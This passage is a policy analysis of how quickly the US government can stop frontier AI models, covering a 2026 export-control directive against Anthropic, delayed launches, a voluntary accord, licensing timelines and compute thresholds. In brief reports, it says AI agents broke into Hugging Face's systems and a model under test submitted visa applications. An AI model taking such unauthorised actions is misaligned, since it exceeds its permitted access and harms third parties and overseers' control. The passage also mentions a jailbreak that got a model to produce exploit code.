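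The US government knew about these safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations to attack them for thousands of hours in total. None of the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests.

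The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. On the same day, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) had described the administration as relying on voluntary cooperation.

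The directive restricted access by citizenship rather than location. Blocking connections from abroad would not have excluded a French engineer working in Chicago. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the directive took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. By its own account, this removed a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

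The directive affected far more people than its wording covered, but the wording was also too narrow for the apparent danger. If the worry was that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to attack computer systems, an American criminal was as much of a problem as a foreign one. The directive did not bar Americans from using the model, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. As Anthropic described it, the directive also did not stop American staff from working on the model or training its successor. It stopped the use of a released model, so it is little evidence of whether the government could halt a training run.

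A later order with the same wording might have a smaller effect if developers could check users' nationality, because they could then cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls for such checks. Developers would first have to collect proof of citizenship from all their users, which many users would dislike.

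Anthropic had 90 minutes to carry out a decision that officials had already made. Neither of the company's statements gives the date officials first learned of the problem, so the case doesn't establish how quickly the government can move from a warning to an order.

### The reason for the directive and Anthropic's objections

The government has not published the directive, and Perez notes that its legal basis is unstated. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. The letter cited national-security authorities but, according to the company, gave no details of the concern, though officials supplied some evidence verbally.

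Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had led to no harmful result. It also argued that stopping Fable 5 achieved little, because other public models could do the same things. Before the controls ended, it tried to reproduce the findings on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the directive kept foreigners from a capability they could get from a Chinese company.

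This comparison is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, but it covers only the examples in Amazon's report. An official might reasonably have worried that a gap found so soon after launch meant there were others, perhaps worse. Anthropic itself thinks perfect resistance is not possible today and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. But the company reports that researchers at CAISI, which is in the department that sent the letter, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Anthropic doesn't say in its statements whether anyone consulted CAISI about the Amazon report before the directive went out.

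The company also warned that a precedent of recalling models for any narrow weakness in their safeguards would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have some such weakness. This would happen only if the government applied that rule consistently, and nobody outside the government knows what rule it applied in this case.

Anthropic wrote that officials should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this action did not meet that description. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the June order, quotes Representative Lori Trahan's related complaint that no federal agency "has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". The Commerce Department was able to act against Anthropic because the company's model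 had foreign users.

### The staged return of the two models

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of American organisations. Its earlier return makes some sense because the measure was about who could use the models. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

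In the meantime, Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. A licensing agency might have attached a similar condition to an approval, but this one came out of negotiations between the company and officials, and the public learned of it from Anthropic.

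The staged return is a useful precedent because AI laws provide little guidance on restarts. But officials published no conditions in advance, so another developer couldn't learn from the case exactly what it would have to fix to get a model back.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded pre-release access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to help test them. In addition, it promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the access to safeguards went further than the executive order, which mentions only access to models.

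The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale considers how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first measure, because Anthropic says weaker models could match it. Governments could use a scale like this to decide when to issue a stop order, since Anthropic points out that they have no agreed standard for when to act. One drawback is that the companies writing the scale might have their own products taken off the market because of it.

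No court ruled on the directive, so the questions about prior restraint and the limits of export controls are as unsettled as they were before June. Anthropic complied, negotiated and had its models back in under three weeks, and a ruling would have come too late to help much.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was due for release while Fable 5 was still unavailable. On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners and told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI said officials had asked for this, and Altman began his announcement with "Bad news". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both statements, along with an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for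 a broad launch. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, about two weeks later than it had planned.

No agency issued an order. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. OpenAI could apparently have gone ahead on 26 June without breaking any law, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models at short notice. Judging by Altman's message, the company probably didn't think the delay was a good idea.

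The delay was a milder intervention than the directive. It affected people who had never had the model, so nobody's work stopped, and selected partners could use the model in the meantime.

### An unpublished framework and the rise of "de facto licensing"

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. On 4 August White House officials presented it to leading AI companies and told them that it would stay private. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies that had not attended the briefing might decide against a review because they knew too little about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories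 were unhappy with the arrangement. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework.

Some of the secrecy is defensible. Publishing a set of hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on them. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still reveal who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can object.

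The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing, in which developers wait for government consent although no law requires it. It says the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. The framework is officially voluntary, but every developer knows that the government has used export controls against a company and could do so again. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to one president holding this power in secret, and fears that he could use it against companies he dislikes.

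GPT-5.6 fits the description well, because OpenAI had a finished model, wanted to release it and waited until officials agreed. Anthropic's behaviour after 30 June also fits. It kept coordinating with the government on which further partners should get Mythos 5, even though the controls had ended. This is weaker evidence, because the government had been involved in the partner programme from the start.

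Two companies cooperating in one summer is weak evidence of a system. Both also had more reason than most to cooperate, because their models were among the most capable at hacking and they already had testing agreements. No known case shows how the government would respond if a developer refused. It might allow the release or use export controls again.

De facto licensing can also cause much of the delay of a formal licensing system while lacking much of what makes a licence valuable to the developer or the public. A developer receives no licence that would protect it from a later stop order. Anthropic had tested extensively with the government and still received the directive. Officials have no duty to review every covered model, so one that nobody submits may reach the public without any check.

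### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then signed a two-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and an order he signed the same day made it the government's preferred term, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

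*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. They would monitor their models' capabilities and behavior in training and in use, and keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, and so would an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent board members would oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

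Unlike the June directive, the accord covers training, but only through the companies' own controls. None of its four layers lets an official delay a release or halt a model. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

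On 4 October Trump announced a task force to deal with the companies, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would head it. Within days, after a State Department spokesman disclosed that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, the Force took its first action, telling AI companies to report and immediately correct any such behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

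The Force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. The Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system through which laboratories warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. If it works, the system could give the government the early information it needs to use a stop power.

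The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have not committed to any course of action if an auditor finds a model unsafe.

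The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that missing them carries no penalties. A company that hired no auditor would break no law, so officials who wanted to act against it would need some other power, such as the export controls they used in June.

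## How long each approach takes from warning to stop

The 90 minutes that Anthropic had to comply in June 2026 covered only the last step of the government's response. Every stop order requires four steps: someone detects the danger, an official decides to act, the government issues a valid order, and the company complies.

A licensing system already in force needs no detection for the models it covers, because they stay off the market until the agency approves them. But the system takes a long time to create, and its advantage ends once a model is approved. If an approved model later turns out to be dangerous, the agency has to go through the same four steps. It also has to detect any developer that never applied.

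### The four steps of a stop order

Detection is usually the least predictable step. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, makes about a thousand test runs on each model, with six attempts at every task. These could in theory finish in a day, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the whole process at one to two weeks or more, because the software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. Evaluators also need access to the model before they can begin.

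An incident can reveal a danger sooner, but officials still need to know which model caused it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez reports that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Until then, nobody could have named the right model in a stop order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, OpenAI would have had up to 15 more days to report the incident.

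Deciding whether to order a stop can take minutes if officials have agreed beforehand what would justify one, or months if experts dispute the evidence. Issuing the order is quick when officials already have a suitable power, as with the Commerce Department's 2022 letter to Nvidia. Compliance is also quick for a model on its developer's own servers, but it may never be complete once people have downloaded the weights.

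A stop order can work within a day if officials already have the evidence and the company cooperates. If nobody outside the company has tested the model, it would probably take a few weeks.

### Passing a law and writing the rules

Congress can act quickly in a crisis, but the time varies a great deal with what the law has to do.

| Law | Crisis | President's signature | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
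| USA PATRIOT Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 days |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | 8 months |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 21 July 2010 | 22 months |

The two fastest laws mostly gave money or powers to existing agencies, while Dodd-Frank rebuilt much of American financial regulation. A stop power for an existing department looks more like the fast laws, and a licensing system more like Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the rules on company accounts, also needed a new scandal to pass. The president signed it five weeks after WorldCom revealed its accounting fraud in late June 2002.

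All four are laws that passed, so they overstate how fast Congress acts. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape in July 2026, and by early December none of the three main bills to regulate frontier AI had become law.

After enactment, an agency has to write the rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 16 rules from four agencies in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). These rules took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all federal rules.

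An older study, GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking*, covered 76 significant FAA rules from the late 1990s. The median time from the formal start to the final rule was two and a half years, excluding any wait before the start. Of the rules that Congress required, the FAA began work on about 60 per cent within six months, but took at least five years to begin a quarter.

Advocacy groups have published shorter averages. The consumer group Public Citizen found that rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year took 2.4 years on average, and those finished in 2016 took 3.8 years, according to *Public Citizen*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 4.4 years for such rules when the agency also asked for public views before drafting them. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports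 a median of 13 months and argues that rulemaking is delayed less than critics believe. In Cato's data, however, the workplace safety agency's four rules took a decade on average because the agency expected resistance from industry and proceeded slowly. A licensing rule for frontier AI would be new, expensive and contested, so it would probably take longer than Cato's median.

Much of this time goes into drafting and analysis, but there are also formal waiting periods. Mark and Scher list up to 90 days for the White House to review the proposed rule, 30 to 180 days for public comment and up to 90 days for the White House to review the final version. If both reviews take the full 90 days, these periods add up to between seven months and a year. Approval to collect information from developers can take most of another year, although an agency can do some of that work in parallel. Mark and Scher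 put the approval process at up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

Agencies can sometimes issue rules faster. President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, and by July regulators had issued an interim rule on preventive care without first publishing a proposal. Cato cites this as an example of almost instant rulemaking. Mark and Scher cite a GAO survey which found that agencies issued about a third of federal rules without prior notice. Congress can also set a deadline too short for the usual White House review.

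Dodd-Frank shows how long the full process can take. Regulators approved the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account, in December 2013, more than five years after Lehman's collapse. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not finish another rule that the act required, on recovering executives' bonuses, until October 2022.

A new stop power would also need a statute, and Congress might take about as long to pass it as a licensing law. Once it passed, an official could use a clearly written stop power the same day. A licensing statute could take effect as fast if it prohibited unlicensed training immediately, but every covered developer would then have to stop because the agency would not yet be able to approve anyone. In practice that would be a moratorium, which Congress would probably find much harder to pass.

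### The 737 MAX before and after its grounding

Boeing announced the 737 MAX in August 2011, first flew it in January 2016 and received certification in March 2017, according to ABC News' *Key events in the troubled history of the Boeing 737 Max*. Boeing spent much of those five and a half years designing and building the aircraft, so certification added less time than that. During the 14 months between the first flight and certification, no airline could carry passengers on it, and nobody had to prove that it was dangerous.

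Once the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it had to issue an order to ground it. The two fatal crashes came on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019. China banned the aircraft the day after the second crash. *Cleared for takeoff* (The Jakarta Post, 2020) reports that American officials at first saw "no basis" for doing the same. President Trump announced the grounding on 13 March, and the FAA issued its order shortly afterwards. The House Transportation Committee (2020) noted in its preliminary findings on the crashes that China, the European Union and Canada had all acted by then.

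The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, but 135 days after the first. Nearly all the delay came from detecting the problem and deciding to act. The agency already had the legal power to ground the aircraft, and airlines could comply as soon as their planes landed.

The return, in effect a second certification, took far longer. The FAA lifted its order on the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, 616 days after issuing it, although some people had expected a simple software fix to put the aircraft back in the air quickly. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the work done in between. The agency and other investigators identified seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the flight-control software to use two computers at once, and tested how it handled failures until August 2020. The FAA flew the aircraft that summer to evaluate it, invited public comments on the changes,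 and approved the final design in November. Airlines still had to modify their aircraft and train their pilots.

Three days is probably too optimistic for AI. A crash is public and easy to attribute to an aircraft type, while a company may be the only one to know that its model has misbehaved. An AI company under a stop order might also be able to copy the model or use it for research, which airlines could not do with a grounded aircraft. The certification times are even less applicable to AI, because no frontier model would still be at the frontier after 14 months of testing.

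### Emergency bans on new drugs

American drug law has an ordinary procedure and an emergency procedure for banning a new substance. In the ordinary procedure, health officials first evaluate the substance. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) then weighs eight factors, such as the potential for abuse and the state of scientific knowledge, and publishes a proposed rule on which interested parties can request a hearing. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court said this usually took 6 to 12 months after police identified a dangerous drug.

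Underground chemists could use those months to sell a slightly altered version of a banned drug legally. In 1984 Congress therefore let the DEA temporarily ban drugs in cases of "imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA has to weigh only three of the eight factors and give 30 days' notice. The ban lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a third year while it works on a permanent rule.

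The DEA used this power against variants of fentanyl, an opioid that had killed many thousands of Americans. It gave notice on 29 December 2017 and, 39 days later, on 6 February 2018, banned the whole family of fentanyl-related substances. The ban was due to expire in 2020, but Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the emergency order.

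The notice period can also prevent a mistake. In August 2016 the DEA announced a plan to temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain. Users and members of Congress objected, and the agency withdrew the plan six weeks later, before the ban took effect.

The emergency procedure is a useful model for a temporary AI order that requires fewer findings than a permanent rule. Its 30-day notice would be a serious problem, because a developer could publish the weights before the order took effect. The 39 days also cover only the legal step. Police had already been finding the drugs for years, and illegal sellers kept selling them after the ban began.

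The DEA could cover drugs that nobody had made yet by describing the chemical structure they would share with fentanyl. AI has no equivalent description, because two models can have almost the same design and very different abilities. An order against "models like this one" would therefore have to rely on test results or computing power.

### How far AI could advance during a delay

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If an AI capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a delay of *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23, in 18 months.

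The difficulty is choosing a capability to measure. METR uses the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, based on how long a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length has doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, or about every 4.3 months. At that rate, it would grow about 18-fold during an 18-month delay. If models could handle eight-hour tasks at the start, their successors could handle tasks of about 146 hours, between three and four working weeks, by the end.

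| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Grounding of the 737 MAX after the second crash | 2% |
| 2 weeks | A METR evaluation | 8% |
| 39 days | Emergency ban on fentanyl variants | 23% |
| 13 months | Cato's median rulemaking | 8-fold |
| 18 months | Start of most SAFE AI Act measures | 18-fold |
| 2.5 years | Median FAA rulemaking | 126-fold |
| 4 years | Average rulemaking in GAO's 2009 study | 2,300-fold |

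The last two figures extend the trend too far to be forecasts, but they show that AI would change greatly during a rulemaking at the ordinary pace. By the same formula, task length would grow about 26-fold in the 616 days that the 737 MAX was grounded, so an AI model under a stop order for that long would probably be obsolete when it returned.

The growth estimate is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a doubling time 10 per cent longer would reduce the 18-fold growth to 14-fold, and one 10 per cent shorter would raise it to 25-fold. If the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, growth would be 32-fold.

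METR's trend is also getting harder to check. Its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond about 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Other evidence suggests that progress on real work is slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If the true doubling time were eight months, task lengths would still grow about five-fold during an 18-month delay, which is a large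 change for a regulator to miss.

The growth in the table matters little for a stop order, because an 8 per cent improvement over two weeks is small. But a model that is already breaking into other companies' computers could do enormous damage in that time. Officials who rely on stop orders should worry more about how fast the harm spreads than about this growth.

### Comparing the cost of mistakes

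Speed matters because a late stop may prevent nothing, but a government also has to consider what is lost by stopping safe models. A simple example, using only invented figures, shows how these two concerns interact.

Suppose a dangerous model causes $100 billion of damage if nobody stops it in time. A licensing system catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and costs $1 billion per model reviewed, including the cost of delay. Stop orders catch only 50 per cent, because officials sometimes notice the danger too late, but they cost nothing unless officials issue one.

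Let *p* be the share of new models that are dangerous. Licensing misses a fifth of the dangerous models, so its expected cost per new model, in billions of dollars, is 20*p* + 1. The expected cost with stop orders is 50*p*. Licensing is cheaper when 30*p* is greater than 1, or equivalently, when more than one new model in 30 is dangerous.

Mistaken stop orders make licensing more attractive. If officials wrongly stop one safe model in 20, at $5 billion each time, stop orders cost an extra $0.25 billion per safe model on average. Licensing is then cheaper when more than about one model in 40 is dangerous. If officials wrongly stop one safe model in five, the extra cost is $1 billion per safe model, the same as a review, and licensing is cheaper however rare dangerous models are.

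A licensing agency can make the same kind of mistake by refusing a safe model. If it did so as often as officials issued mistaken orders, and each mistake cost the same, the errors would cancel out and the threshold would return to one in 30.

The result also depends on how quickly officials issue orders. If better detection let them catch 70 per cent of dangerous models in time, and they issued no mistaken orders, licensing would be worth its cost only if more than one model in 10 was dangerous. At 80 per cent, licensing would never be worth its cost, because it would catch no more dangerous models than the orders and would still cost $1 billion per model. Raising the damage to $1 trillion instead would lower the threshold to one in 300. Nobody knows the real values well enough to choose between licensing and orders this way, and the calculation doesn't work for a catastrophe that allows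 no recovery.

The example so far assumes that both systems already exist. Suppose instead that one model in 20 is dangerous, developers finish ten models a year, and officials make no mistakes with safe ones. Licensing would then save $5 billion a year compared with stop orders. But if the government spent four years creating the licensing system and had no stop power in the meantime, the extra damage would come to $100 billion, which licensing would take 20 years to make up.

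## Rules and thresholds that fall behind the technology

AI rules become outdated as the technology changes. A rule has to name something that officials can measure and developers can check in advance. Whether a model could do serious harm is hard to measure, so officials choose a proxy for it. The proxy works only while it rises and falls with the danger, and that link weakens as developers find cheaper ways to build capable models.

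### What a count of operations measures

A FLOP count is the total number of multiplications and additions that chips perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens (fragments of words), and then by six. For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate this estimate before training starts. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect small companies.

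The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Act defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition adjusts as the most advanced models improve, but it is harder to apply than a number.

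Neither number marks a known point of danger. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, also used a threshold of 10^26. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), no research suggested that models above that line were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mainly wanted to cover the generation after GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill also used tiers of computing power.

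*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. It supports using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A licensing system can follow this advice by using a compute threshold only to decide who must apply for a licence. But a dangerous model below the threshold would still not need one.

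### Why the count has become less informative

In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better when they use more computing power per answer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly would have fallen outside SB 1047.

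When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the effect of run-time computing on hacking tasks, each doubling of the tokens a model could use per attempt raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives an illustration in which heavy use of run-time computing cuts the training needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. None of the threshold regimes Ansari surveyed covers run-time computing.

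Newer training methods have had a similar effect. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer that once spent $200 million on the main training run and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on the main run and $2 million on later training. Epoch AI expected total training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, because companies could not keep expanding the later stage so quickly. Training compute therefore still matters, but it is a worse guide than before to which of two models is more capable.

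Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens the link further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. One with 14 billion weights scored 93.9 per cent on a mathematics test, against 97.3 per cent for R1, which uses 37 billion weights at a time. The gap was wider on a science test, at 59.1 per cent against 71.5. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by far more for narrow ones. The narrow savings should worry a regulator more, because the rule may exist to control a single ability, such as hacking.

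Training also gets more efficient every year. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts *r* at around 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table applies these rates to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

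| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations are enough | Operations needed after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a Berkeley institute that favours an international halt to AI development, gives estimates that are higher still, at 60-fold a year with one way of weighting the data and 16-fold with another.

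All these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Changes in algorithms alone seem unlikely to explain a gain that large. Better data probably accounts for much of it, and some methods help more in larger training runs. If the gains depend heavily on scale, small runs will become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests.

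Computing power has become cheaper, so more developers cross any fixed threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The same threshold can cover many ordinary models and miss a small one that reasons well. Raising it would exclude the ordinary models but miss more of the capable small ones.

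It is getting harder to define what counts as computing power used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after release, a regulator also has to decide when training ends. Each answer gives developers another way to stay just below the threshold.

### When approval preserves old safety methods

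An agency that uses an outdated threshold licenses the wrong models, but an outdated safety standard could be worse because it could make the licensed models more dangerous.

A developer above the threshold needs approval for everything it does, including using a new safety method. Suppose its researchers find a better way to train a model not to deceive people. To use it, the company has to gather new evidence and risk a delay or refusal, whereas the old method will almost certainly pass. The reviewer also has a reason to prefer the old method, because everyone will blame the agency if it approves a new method that fails, but few people will notice if it delays one that would have worked. Over time, all the licensed companies could end up using methods that were designed for much weaker models and have the same faults.

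A safety-testing rule could quickly become outdated if it fixed the computing budget for tests. An agency might sensibly adopt such a rule to make developers' results comparable, but AISI found in 2026 that fixed-budget tests can systematically understate what AI agents can do. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 per cent, and newer models benefited most, so results under the rule would have become more misleading with each generation.

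Forecasts can become outdated even faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projections.

The argument that rules lock in outdated safety methods assumes that developers would otherwise adopt the best ones, but competition may discourage them from doing so. An agency could also treat its standard as a minimum and let companies add to it. That would work for extra tests or monitoring, but not for a method that replaces an approved one, because someone would still have to decide whether the replacement is better.

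### Ways to keep a rule up to date

One remedy is to require a result and let developers choose how to achieve it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as broadly this kind of law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims. The report presents this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy but late ones leave society exposed.

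SB 53 doesn't require permission, though. If an agency had to approve each company's approach, reviewers might prefer familiar methods even under a broad standard, and companies would probably copy whatever passed last time. A broad standard would still help, because an agency can change its habits more easily than Congress can change a statute.

Lawmakers can also let an agency update the thresholds. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission's research centre published studies of the question that October (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities,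 categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). A review is among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026).

In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, although tens of models were about to cross it. In September, Ansari still listed the threshold as in force. The legal power to update a rule quickly isn't enough. People also have to agree on the new number, and companies that want relief will push for a higher one even if smaller models are becoming more dangerous.

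A yearly deadline, like the one for definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act, would at least force a decision. But if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, a compute threshold would be ten times too high by its next revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that even frequent, expert updates can't keep training compute useful as a measure if capabilities increasingly come from other sources.

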